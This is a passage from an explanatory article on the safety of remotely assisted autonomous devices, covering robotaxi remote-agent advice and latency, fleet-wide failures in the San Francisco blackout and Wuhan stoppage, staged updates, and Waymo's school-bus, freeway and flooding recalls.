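If the agent is wrong 2% of the time, the agent's answer should lower the car's estimate from 50% to 2%, from 90% to 16%, or from 99% to 67%. In the last two cases, the car should wait or ask again. The calculation assumes that the car and the agent make independent mistakes. If both rely on the same poor image, the answer should change the car's estimate less.

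It isn't clear how confident the robotaxi was, or how its software combines an answer with its own perception. But the case does show that giving a device the final say offers little protection if it accepts false information and then reasons correctly from it.

### What seven companies told the senator

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, reports that all seven companies said their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, and argues that the Austin school bus incident casts doubt on this. That is a fair criticism of any promise that covers all advice, but Waymo's more specific claim, that its cars refuse unsafe paths, could still be true.

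None of the companies disclosed how often humans help. Waymo argued that the number of requests is a poor measure of its software, because a car may request help when it could proceed without it, and it resolves the vast majority of its requests before anyone answers. That is a good reason not to rank companies by requests alone, since a more cautious car may send more of them. But without both the number of requests and the error rate, nobody outside Waymo can judge the risk, because they can't tell whether wrong answers like the one in Austin happen once in a thousand times or once in a million.

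Qualifications also differed. About half of Waymo's remote agents work in the Philippines and need a Philippine driving licence, not an American one, although Waymo trains them in local US road rules. The other companies require American licences, apart from Motional's exception for a few workers with disabilities. Markey's office asks whether the agent in the Austin case had an American licence, but the agent worked in Michigan, so the incident is weak evidence against using overseas staff. The agent thought the school bus's signals were off, so knowing the law on school buses would not have helped.

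Waymo's general reply, in its blog post *Advice, not control* (2026), is that its agents don't watch cars continuously or drive them, but answer specific questions with advice that the car can use or reject. This is accurate about the steering but less reassuring about the decisions, because in Austin the car had stopped correctly and moved off only after the agent answered. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reports that Markey asked the road safety regulator to investigate and was preparing a bill.

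### When a delay of 300 milliseconds matters

Markey's office also collected the companies' figures for latency, the time a signal takes to travel between the vehicle and the remote worker. The last column shows how far a car travels in that time at 30 mph (13.4 metres per second).

| Company | One-way delay | Distance at 30 mph |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms, worst case 500 ms | 1.3–1.9 m, worst case 6.7 m |
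| Waymo, American centres | 150 ms | 2.0 m |
| Nuro | 200 ms | 2.7 m |
| Waymo, Philippine centres | 250 ms | 3.4 m |
| Motional | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it | 4.0 m and 1.1 m |
| Zoox | Worst case 333 ms | 4.5 m |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not disclosed | Unknown |

The figures are not strictly comparable, since Waymo gave medians and some others gave averages or ranges. Remote driving is affected by delays in both directions. With Motional's delays, a remote driver would see a hazard 300 milliseconds late, and a braking command would take another 80 milliseconds to reach the car. At 30 mph, the car would travel about 5 metres before it responded, even if the driver reacted instantly. Motional doesn't use remote driving, but the example shows why Tesla's 10 mph limit is sensible. At that speed, a car travels 1.3 metres during a 300-millisecond delay.

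A stopped car covers no distance while it waits, so the same delay matters little. The office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but it found no equivalent threshold for remote assistance. The office is concerned that dangerous situations can develop within tenths of a second. That is a good reason to have the car avoid collisions without human help, which the companies say it does.

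The person usually takes much longer to respond than the signal takes to travel. Waymo puts the average time from request to answer at "a matter of seconds", including the agent's thinking time. A bus travelling at 30 mph covers 67 metres in five seconds, but only 1.3 metres in the difference between Waymo's American and Philippine signal delays. The average doesn't show the longest waits, which depend on staffing and on how many cars request help at once.

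After a collision, it is usually worth waiting a few seconds for a person's judgement. In Santa Monica, California, a Waymo car braked but hit a student, who had minor injuries, and then stopped in its lane. The NTSB reports that an agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. This is close to what Koopman recommended after the Cruise crash.

However, Waymo also told Markey that its cars are designed to pull over when they detect a collision, whether or not a worker has confirmed it. Waymo didn't explain how the car first checks that nobody is underneath. Without a reliable check, Waymo could repeat Cruise's mistake.

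### Remote workers in the home

Some home robots rely on people to control them remotely for tasks their software hasn't learned. When 1X opened orders for its NEO humanoid in October 2025, it planned to have workers in virtual reality headsets control the robot for such tasks. Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal tried NEO before the launch and reported that a person was controlling it during the chores she saw, and that it took five minutes to load three items into a dishwasher.

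Latency matters even though the robot moves slowly. A robot hand moving at half a metre per second travels 15 centimetres in 300 milliseconds, enough to knock over a glass or hit a child who reaches in. The robot therefore has to keep its balance and limit its force without waiting for the remote worker.

The worker also sees inside someone's home. 1X said that owners would approve remote sessions and could put areas off limits, and that its software could blur people in the video. These controls are useful, but a visitor may not know that a stranger is watching, and a child can't meaningfully consent.

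Recordings can cause harm after the session ends. Eileen Guo reported in MIT Technology Review in 2022 that images from test versions of the Roomba robot vacuum, including one of a woman on the toilet, had ended up on social media. Contract workers had received the images to label as training data. The manufacturer, iRobot, said the testers had agreed to share data, but they probably did not expect the images to appear on social media.

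Robotaxi companies can limit this intrusion more easily. Motional's remote workers see only through the car's outside cameras, and May Mobility doesn't keep the raw video after a session. A home robot has to show the room because the task is there. For a simple question about two bowls, it could send a cropped photograph instead of live video, or ask the owner first. But cropping and blurring remove context, and a worker who can't see a toddler beside the table may tell the robot to go ahead.

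## When many devices fail or ask for help at once

The cars in a robotaxi fleet share software, mobile networks and remote workers, so one event can disable several safeguards, or many cars, at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. A product with three good safeguards can therefore be much less safe than it would be if the safeguards failed independently.

### Why layers multiply safety, and when they don't

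Suppose that a dangerous situation leads to harm only if three safeguards all fail, and that each fails once in every 100 times it is needed. If they fail independently, the probability that all three fail is:

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001, or once in a million

Layered safeguards owe much of their good reputation to this calculation, since three mediocre layers seem to add up to an excellent one. But it holds only if the failure of one safeguard makes the failure of the others no more likely. The general rule for safeguards A, B and C is:

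P(all fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has) × P(C fails, given that A and B have)

Suppose that 5% of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that disables all three. That cause alone makes them fail together in 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 of cases, or once in 2,000, which is 500 times the rate in the first calculation. Adding a fourth safeguard exposed to the same cause wouldn't reduce this figure, but halving the shared failures would nearly halve it.

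Cars in a fleet that run the same software tend to react alike to a strange situation, whereas human drivers react in different ways. In *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, Koopman tells Yoshida that even if 98% of cars handle an emergency correctly, a fleet of 1,000 still has a lot of cars in trouble.

If each of 1,000 cars had a 2% chance of getting stuck, 20 would get stuck on average. If they failed independently, the number would hardly ever exceed 35, and a city could probably tow that many. But if they all failed for the same reason, there could be a one-in-50 chance that all 1,000 would get stuck together. The average is 20 in both cases, so readers can't tell which risk a company runs if it reports only its average failure rate.

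### Whether humans and AI make different mistakes

Asking a human adds a layer of protection only if the human tends to be right where the AI is wrong. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) makes this argument about laboratory safety. If a researcher detects 80% of hazards and an AI assistant detects 70%, and their errors are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of hazards. A tired researcher who detects half of the hazards would miss 50% alone, but only 15% with the assistant.

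The 6% depends entirely on independence. With the same two accuracy figures, the result could be much better or worse:

| How the errors relate | Hazards that get through |
|---|---|
| The human and the AI never miss the same hazard | 0% |
| Their errors are independent | 6% |
| The AI misses everything the human misses | 20% |
| The human always accepts the AI's verdict | 30% |

In the last row, the laboratory is less safe with the AI than with the researcher alone. Radpour also regards uncritical deference as the most dangerous case, but expects an AI adviser's errors to be largely unrelated to human lapses of attention, because a language model doesn't get tired or develop tunnel vision. This is plausible for fatigue, but less so when the human and the AI rely on the same poor camera image.

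The laboratory assistant also checks everything, whereas a robotaxi's remote worker sees only the cases the car escalates. Even in those cases, a worker with perfect judgement can't help in time if 800 other cars are ahead in the queue.

### How a queue forms

Waymo reported in February 2026 that it had a fleet of 3,000 cars and about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any time. Companies don't publish how often their cars ask for help or how long an answer takes, so the rates in this example are invented.

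Suppose all 3,000 cars are in use, each sends one request an hour, and each request occupies an agent for 30 seconds. That is 3,000 × 30 = 90,000 seconds of work per hour. An agent works 3,600 seconds in an hour, so on average 25 of the company's 70 agents are busy. If each car sent four requests an hour, the company would need 100 agents, and a queue would form.

The queue doesn't grow indefinitely, because a car waiting for an answer sends no new requests. Seventy agents can answer 140 requests a minute. If each moving car sends a request every 15 minutes, 2,100 moving cars are enough to keep all the agents busy. The other 900 cars are standing still, 70 of them with an agent and 830 in the queue. A new request waits about six minutes (830 / 140).

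| Requests per car per hour | Agents needed to avoid a queue | Cars waiting, with 70 agents | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 0 | None |
| 2 | 50 | 0 | None |
| 3 | 75 | 130 | 1 minute |
| 4 | 100 | 830 | 6 minutes |
| 8 | 200 | 1,880 | 13 minutes |

The service looks healthy at two requests an hour but is in serious trouble at four, so a company that watches only its average waiting time would get little warning. Harder questions have the same effect as more questions, since two requests an hour that take a minute each also need 100 agents.

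A problem in one city can generate more requests than Waymo's 70 agents can handle. If 800 cars in a blacked-out city each request help every five minutes, they need 80 agents, and the other 2,200 cars still need about 18. The real margin may be smaller than this example suggests, because the 70 agents include a team that also handles collisions and talks to emergency services. Stopped cars can also block others, which then request help too.

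### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, including its traffic lights. According to Smart Cities Dive (2025), the outage began at 1:09 p.m., peaked two hours later and affected about 130,000 customers of the utility PG&E.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns, but they sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company introduced these checks out of caution during its early deployment, and that they worked in smaller outages. In this larger outage, so many requests arrived at once that the agents fell behind, and cars stood at intersections waiting for answers.

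Waymo says its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. They also stopped 1,593 times in the affected area, according to data Waymo gave the state regulator, reported by The Voice of San Francisco. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) adds that each stop lasted at least two minutes. Just over 800 cars entered the area, so they averaged about two stops each. That might be tolerable for one car on an empty street, but it was far too many for a fleet in a city that was already jammed. It is unclear whether Waymo counts a crossing as successful if the car first blocked the intersection for ten minutes.

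The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that people had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times. At least three cars obstructed emergency services. Cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had started the problem.

The city struggled to report any of this because the hotline for emergency workers was overloaded too. The city's emergency department called it 31 times. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to leave the streets. A little after 7 p.m., about six hours after the outage began, Waymo announced that it was suspending service, according to Mission Local (2025). Service resumed the next afternoon.

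Accounts differ on when the trouble became visible. At a city hearing in March, Waymo's Chinmay Jain said that the cars coped at first, but that requests overwhelmed the agents as the blackout continued into the evening. The head of the emergency department said that problems began almost immediately. Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell (2025), in *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?*, found one complaint about a stalled Waymo from 2:30 p.m. and 20 more from between 4:30 and just after 10 p.m. Both accounts could be true if a few cars stalled in the afternoon and the queue grew later, in which case Waymo had several hours of warning.

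The cause of the delays isn't entirely settled either. Two days after the blackout, a Waymo spokesperson partly blamed "local connectivity" for the blackout's effect, but the company's fuller account a day later mentions only the spike in requests. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suggests that the cars may have rejected the advice they received, or that Waymo may have managed its queue badly. A backlog is the best-supported explanation, since it also fits the long waits on the hotline, but the network may have made it worse.

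Waymo could resolve much of this by publishing the number of requests and the waiting times. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that in January the company cited trade secrets and declined to tell the state regulator even how many cars had stalled. At the March hearing it still wouldn't disclose how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

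Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" because the company could not help so many cars at once, and said it should have suspended service as soon as they began to have trouble. The timeline supports his point about suspending service, but the software's routine requests for confirmation were also part of the problem. In the earlier robotaxi example, if a long queue raises the cost of a request from $5 to $500, the cost rule for escalation raises the threshold for asking from about 2% to 7%. A confirmation rule that ignores the queue can't make this adjustment, so it sends the most requests when the agents have the least time for them.

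### The Wuhan stoppage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. Police began to receive reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026).

Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) cites a traffic police officer who put the number of stalled cars at 100 or more, and local media reports that some passengers were inside for nearly two hours. The doors could open, but some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on 凤凰网科技, estimates that 80 to 100 cars stalled, some on the city's ring roads, and says that several drivers rear-ended them. Police reported no injuries.

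The help lines worked for only some passengers. One man pressed the emergency button several times, but the system ended each call. He called customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered, 凤凰网科技 reports, and rescuers were slow to arrive. Another passenger, quoted by 金融科技日报 (2026), saw a message promising staff within five minutes. After ten minutes the passenger pressed the button, reached an agent within seconds, learned there was a network fault and got out.

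No official cause appears to have been published by late November 2026. Police called the event a system failure in their preliminary statement, and in April a city transport official promised that the findings would be made public. In early September, 金融科技日报 found that Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or what it had changed. The article on 凤凰网科技 says, without giving a source, that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform and then followed a rule to stop where they were. This explanation fits what the agent told the second passenger.

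If that account is right, one lost connection stopped the cars and may also have cut them off from the people who could have helped them move. Extra agents would have shortened the queue in San Francisco, but in Wuhan they might not have been able to reach the cars.

Apollo Go suspended commercial service throughout Wuhan the next day. In late April, The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026) reported that China had stopped issuing new permits for driverless cars, at least the second such pause after an incident involving Baidu. The freeze also affected Baidu's competitors. The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports* explains that companies couldn't add cars to their fleets, start pilot projects or enter new cities. The authorities also told local governments to strengthen their safety reviews,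 according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026).

China was issuing permits again by July, according to San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* (2026). In August, people in three outer districts of Wuhan could again hail Apollo Go cars, although some waited a long time without getting one. The recovery was still incomplete in November, when local officials said the company was testing on roads in one district to prepare for a phased return of commercial service, according to 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026). China allowed robotaxi fleets to grow again before the public had an explanation of why the Wuhan fleet had stopped.

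American authorities imposed no comparable freeze after the San Francisco blackout. Gioino (2026), in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*, says the blackout is probably the closest parallel to Wuhan and notes that no federal rules followed. A freeze limits how many cars the next failure can affect, but it doesn't fix the cars already on the road.

### Staffing for a surge

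Bilal Mahmood, the city supervisor who led the San Francisco hearing, wants Waymo to be able to call on a much larger workforce in an emergency. In the queue example, 30 more agents would be enough for four requests an hour. But they would have to start quickly, because about 400 cars would be waiting within ten minutes of the surge. At eight requests an hour, the company would need 130 more agents, and keeping that many on standby for a rare event would be expensive.

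In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, said the government should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. She and Koopman also want companies to get further permits once their fleets pass a certain size. This makes sense, because a procedure that works for 50 cars may fail with 1,000 of the same cars.

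The order in which agents answer matters too. Smith noticed that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others. If agents answer in order of arrival, they may spend time on a car that can't move until the one in front of it does. It would be better to free the front car first, and to put a car that is blocking an ambulance ahead of both. Waymo told the hearing that it had created a system for ranking problems by urgency. Supervisors also discussed paying workers from delivery companies such as DoorDash to help stalled cars on the street.

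Reducing the number of requests for help may be cheaper than hiring people to answer them. Waymo can now notify its whole fleet of a regional outage, so that cars at dark traffic signals don't need to request help. If this cut the rate in the example from four requests an hour to one, 25 agents could handle the work. However, a false message would reach every car at once, so each car still has to check for cross traffic itself. The approach also works only if the message reaches the cars.

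### Fallbacks that need no network

A car can reach a safe place without outside help only if it carries everything it needs to get there. China's draft mandatory safety standard for automated driving, completed in June 2026, would require cars to respond sensibly using their own systems when communication is unstable or remote help fails, according to an article on 凤凰网科技.

A connection to a second mobile network would keep remote help available if one network had a fault, but it would be much less useful in a blackout that shut down both networks' masts.

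When a traffic light is out, it could be enough for the car's fallback to cross when the way is clear, turn into a quieter street and park, rather than finish the trip. This is harder for a whole fleet, because 800 cars at six metres each need nearly five kilometres of free kerb and can't all head for the same nearby street.

Insulin pumps are less exposed to this kind of queue, because each wearer responds to their own pump and the pump can deliver insulin at its preset rate without a network. If many pumps lose their sensor signals at once, however, their wearers may all phone the manufacturer. Home robots that rely on remote workers have the same problem as robotaxis, since a power cut could disconnect every robot on a street.

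### Staged updates

A faulty software update can make many devices fail for the same reason. Companies can limit the damage by sending each update to a few devices first and expanding only if nothing goes wrong. Suppose a company installs an update on 30 of its 3,000 cars. If the update makes cars stop without warning, only those 30 stop, and the agents can cope. The same precaution applies to changes in the cloud service, which may affect every car even though nothing on board has changed.

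A small first stage finds common faults much more reliably than rare ones. Thirty cars running for a week provide 210 car-days. By the 3/n rule, a week without a failure rules out only failure rates above about one in 70 car-days. At that rate, a fleet of 3,000 would have more than 40 failures a day. The trial also would not show how the cars behave in a citywide blackout unless one happened that week.

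### Suspending service early

Suspending service reduces the number of cars that can get stuck, but it takes transport away when people may need it. Some of San Francisco's trains also stopped running during the blackout. Waymo told the hearing it did not pause service immediately because its protocol is to get riders safely to their destinations.

A company can refuse new bookings without abandoning anyone. Cars with passengers finish their trips, and empty cars park. If half of the cars in the queue example were empty and parked, the remaining 1,500 would need only 50 agents at four requests per car per hour, and the queue would clear.

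The decision to suspend service should follow a trigger set in advance, because managers may keep hoping during an emergency that it will end soon. Waymo decided to suspend service around the time it became clear that PG&E's estimates for restoring power had been too optimistic. A company could instead stop taking bookings whenever cars wait more than a minute for an answer. In the example, waits would pass that limit about three minutes after the surge began. A false alarm would lose the company some fares and annoy some customers, but that is less serious than blocking an ambulance.

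The following week, Waymo acted earlier, pausing service in San Francisco on 25 December after forecasters warned of possible flash floods and power cuts, according to a CNBC report that Slashdot summarises. Waymo didn't say whether regulators had required the pause.

### Rehearsing the whole event

A simulation of one car at one dark traffic signal can't reveal a shortage of human agents. Engineers would have to simulate hundreds of cars together, with a limited number of agents, slow answers and streets that fill up as cars stop. They could then cut the network connection partway through the simulation and see how many cars still get out of the way.

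Koopman also wants a full-scale rehearsal in San Francisco, like the emergency exercise that American airports have to hold every three years. These exercises can expose mistakes that nobody thought to simulate, such as a wrong phone number for a hospital. A rehearsal in San Francisco could have tested how quickly Waymo's emergency hotline would answer when hundreds of cars needed help.

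## Updates, recalls and legal duties after release

After release, a product's logs record problems that earlier tests missed, and the manufacturer can use those logs to improve the software. Robotaxi companies can do this within days, because they own their cars and update them remotely. But earlier test results may no longer apply to the updated product.

### From logs to a new release

A typical update cycle runs as follows:

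1. Each device records its fallbacks and escalations, along with its software version, its sensor data and what happened next.
2. Engineers group similar events and look for a common cause.
3. They turn the events into simulated scenarios.
4. They change the software, then run the new scenarios and all the old ones.
5. They install the new version on a few devices and expand the release if nothing goes wrong.
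6. They check whether the original problem comes back.

For each request for help, the log should include the question, the picture the worker saw, the worker's answer and how long the worker took to give it. Without the picture, engineers can't tell whether the worker overlooked something or the camera never showed it.

Counts of fallbacks are easy to misread. Suppose an update cuts a robotaxi fleet's emergency stops from 40 to 20 per million miles. The cars may have become better at avoiding danger, or the engineers may have made the monitor less sensitive. Replaying the earlier stops through the new software would help to settle this by showing whether the cars still stop for the real hazards among them.

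These logs miss any mistake the device doesn't detect, such as a robotaxi treating a closed lane as open. The company has to find these mistakes in other ways, for example by reviewing samples of ordinary driving, complaints and traffic tickets. Similarly, an insulin pump records its own alarms but not the carbohydrates its wearer forgot to enter.

### Why an update can invalidate earlier evidence

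Frequent updates leave little safety evidence for each version. Suppose a company replaces its driving software every four weeks, and its 3,000 cars each cover 150 miles a day. Each version then drives 12.6 million miles. If nobody dies in those miles, the 3/n rule excludes only death rates above about 24 per 100 million miles, roughly 22 times the human rate that RAND used. A stronger claim has to rely on evidence from earlier versions.

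If an update only changes how a car chooses a parking space, most of the evidence about its braking on motorways still applies. Engineers can check this by running recorded scenes through both versions and studying every scene where the decisions differ. This check is weaker for situations missing from the recordings. The check matters more for neural networks, because training on new examples of roadworks can slightly change how a network responds to cyclists.

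A new camera, a revised map or different instructions for remote workers can change what happens on the road even when the driving software stays the same. A feature that was harmless for years can also become dangerous when engineers change something else, as Waymo found with school buses.

### The school bus recall

In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect has to report it to NHTSA and recall the product. For a robotaxi, this usually means a software update that doesn't require a workshop visit. Waymo's account of the school bus defect is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles.

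Waymo designed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. That feature caused no known trouble with stopped school buses until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After the release, the software classified some cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle. Those cars then drove on to clear the path while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

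Most of the fleet received that release in mid-September. On 22 September a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then went past it. Nobody issued a ticket, but Waymo's monitoring picked up the event. Engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such cases, and on 30 October a company committee approved an urgent fix outside the normal release schedule. Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. When the company decided on a recall on 2 December, every affected car already had the new software. Waymo knew of 12 tickets related to the defect and no collisions.

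The loop worked fairly quickly here, but violations continued. In a letter that NHTSA published, the Austin school district counted 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week. Five came after 5 November, when Waymo assured the district in writing that updates were in place. The rollout lasted until 17 November, so some of the cars involved may not have had the fix yet.

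That can't explain the later cases. Ekbatani (2026) reports in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that the district had counted 24 violations by 14 January. Waymo had also tested its software with the district's buses in December. The latest violation was on 12 January, so it was probably the one in which a remote agent wrongly told a robotaxi that a bus's signals were off. If so, it had a different cause from the defect in the recall, and the fix may have corrected that defect even though violations continued.

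On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

Most of the Waymo school bus incidents NHTSA counted came after the software fix, but this doesn't show that the fix failed, because the later period was much longer. Eight weeks passed between the first known event and the end of the rollout, and about 50 weeks between then and the query. If NHTSA counted incidents throughout, and the fix had cut their rate by 80%, more than half would still fall in the later period. The total number of incidents would settle whether the fix reduced the rate, but Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software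 Fix* (2026) notes that NHTSA's summary marks that number as confidential.

Waymo says it has received no tickets over school buses since March. At Austin's earlier rate of 1.5 violations a week, the chance of two school weeks without one would be only 5%, so a spring without violations would be good evidence of improvement there. It would be much weaker evidence that violations had stopped, because ruling out a rate of one a year would take about three years without a violation. Violations can also go unticketed, as the first known one did.

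### Closed lanes on freeways

Waymo's trouble with freeway construction zones returned after a larger set of changes. The table shows the events of 2026 in order.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six times, cars in Phoenix drive past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes with active construction |
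| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving |
| 8 June | Waymo decides on a recall of 3,871 vehicles |
| 16–29 June | New software reaches all the driverless cars |
| 25 June | Waymo begins to return to freeways |
| 1 October–6 November | Eight incidents involve closed lanes |
| 6 November | Waymo updates its software to reduce exposure to closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three more cars enter lanes closed with cones |
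| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files a second freeway recall, covering 4,488 vehicles |

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) is the source for the events up to June. Waymo had already restricted freeway driving in April, then lifted the restriction after improving how its cars learn of and respond to closures. In May its cars failed differently, by driving between cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo said the cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both.

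The June remedy combined several safeguards. Waymo improved how the cars recognise construction zones and gave those zones higher priority. It also introduced a degraded mode in which the cars slow down when they detect that they may be in a construction zone, and expanded what remote workers can do to help a car that has entered one. Waymo also made operational changes meant to keep cars away from planned roadworks.

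Eleven more incidents followed in the autumn, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026), which takes the figure from the second recall filing. The count starts on 1 October, 14 weeks after the cars began returning to freeways, and it is unclear whether any incidents occurred in between. If none did, the June software may have worked for the closures the cars encountered that summer, and something may have changed by October, such as the software, the amount of freeway driving or the kinds of roadworks. If some did, the remedy may never have been adequate.

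The descriptions of the two defects overlap heavily, but the recalls have separate numbers and different scopes. The June recall concerns cars that enter construction zones and drive through them at speed, and covers only the fifth generation of Waymo's driving system. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the November recall concerns closed freeway lanes and covers the fifth and sixth generations. Waymo does not describe the second defect as a failure of the first remedy in any of the published accounts.

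California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's robotaxi permits, found that Waymo's cars kept entering active construction zones despite corrective measures, according to Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. The DMV also cited a car that tried to pass highway patrol vehicles while they were holding back traffic.

The dates don't fully match. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that, according to the DMV, three cars entered a closure on Route 101 on 5 November. These entries could be among the eight incidents up to 6 November. But the recall filing dates a group of three to 9 November, so either there were two such groups or one of the dates is wrong.

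The California DMV banned Waymo from the state's freeways by changing its permit, Potter writes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The restriction will last until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. After the ban, Waymo stopped its freeway service in every other market.

Waymo points out that the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries. This is consistent with the DMV's finding that they posed an "imminent hazard". Even if almost one in four such incidents ended in a collision, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in eleven incidents. A line of cones gives a road worker little protection from a car moving at speed, so waiting for a collision would have been a poor way to measure the risk.

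### What Waymo disclosed about its tests

The recall filings contain very little about testing. For the school bus fix, Waymo wrote only that the rollout followed "successful validation". For the construction-zone fix, neither NHTSA's 17 June version of the filing nor the 2 July update describes any tests. Readers can't tell whether Waymo used simulation, a closed course or supervised driving, which cone layouts it tried, or what counted as a pass.

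Neither recall should therefore be cited as a failure of simulation. A fix could fail because the simulation had poor fidelity or coverage, because a physical test included too few variations, or because a later update undid part of the fix. The filings do show that outsiders cannot judge a fix solely from a company's statement that it has validated it.

Waymo could make its disclosures more useful without revealing any code. It could publish the number of closure layouts it tested, the share that were new to the software, and how often cars entered a closed lane before and after the update. NHTSA already requires eight quarterly reports and then three annual ones after a recall notice, and these reports are an obvious place for the lane-entry figures.

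### Restricting the product while engineers work

A manufacturer can respond to a defect faster by narrowing the product's operational design domain than by rewriting its software. Waymo did this after an empty robotaxi drove into a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit on 20 April 2026. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the robotaxi detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but did not stop before entering it.

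Slowing down was the wrong fallback because a car that enters deep water can lose control even at low speed. It needed to stop or turn round. On the same day, Waymo used weather-related controls and changes to the cars' maps to exclude more places and times with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. The recall covered all 3,791 driverless vehicles in the fleet, and every one had the interim remedy that day. By contrast, eight weeks passed between the first known school bus event and the last car's software update.

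A restriction like this doesn't require the car to judge the depth of water, the task it had just failed, but it does depend on predicting where the danger will be. Weather controls may keep cars off a low-lying road in a storm, but they won't help when a water main bursts on a dry day. Passengers also lose some trips that would have been safe.

An interim remedy can last a long time because the urgency fades once dangerous trips stop. NHTSA guarded against this in its letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), which marked the final remedy as "not supplied" and required Waymo to amend its report.

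Waymo used the same approach for the second freeway recall. Its cars are staying off freeways while it develops a remedy, which prevents them from entering closed freeway lanes. Deciding when to let them back matters more. After the June recall, Waymo began installing new software and resumed freeway driving nine days later. It could instead return in steps, starting with a few cars on routes with no planned roadworks and moving to the next step only after the cars have handled a set number of closures correctly.

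Another recall, filed the same day, dealt with human traffic control. A Waymo car had followed an officer's directions at an intersection, but something then temporarily obstructed the officer, and the car was in a collision. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo completed the software update for this defect on 6 November, before it filed the recall. Because the fix was ready, Waymo did not need to withdraw from intersections, which city taxis can hardly avoid.

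### Why a good average can coexist with repeated failures

In November 2026 Fortune reported Waymo's finding that, over more than 270 million driverless miles up to the end of June, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. This is strong evidence that the service prevents injuries overall, even allowing for the company's interest in the result and the judgement needed to choose comparable drivers. The distance is close to the 275 million miles that RAND calculated, but RAND's figure was for deaths, not injuries.

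The average is a poor measure of how Waymo's cars handle closed lanes, partly because those incidents caused no crashes, so they aren't counted. Suppose, for illustration, that human drivers have one injury crash per million miles. Over 270 million miles they would have 270, and Waymo's cars about 49. If eleven closed-lane incidents had occurred in the same period and each had injured someone, Waymo's total would rise to 60. That would still be 78% fewer than human drivers, but the public would probably regard eleven injured road workers as a scandal.

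A car can even be much worse than people at something rare. Let sᵢ be the share of human drivers' injury crashes that happen in situation i, and ρᵢ the car's crash rate in that situation divided by the human rate. For the same mix of driving, the car's overall rate relative to human drivers is:

R = Σ sᵢρᵢ

Suppose that closed lanes account for 0.1% of human injury crashes, and that the car is ten times as dangerous there. If its crash rate everywhere else is 17% of the human rate, the result is:

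R = (0.999 × 0.17) + (0.001 × 10) ≈ 0.18

That is 82% fewer injury crashes, despite a tenfold risk in one situation. These numbers are invented, and nobody has published Waymo's actual crash risk in closed lanes. But they illustrate why a regulator can accept the average crash rate and still restrict a particular kind of driving.

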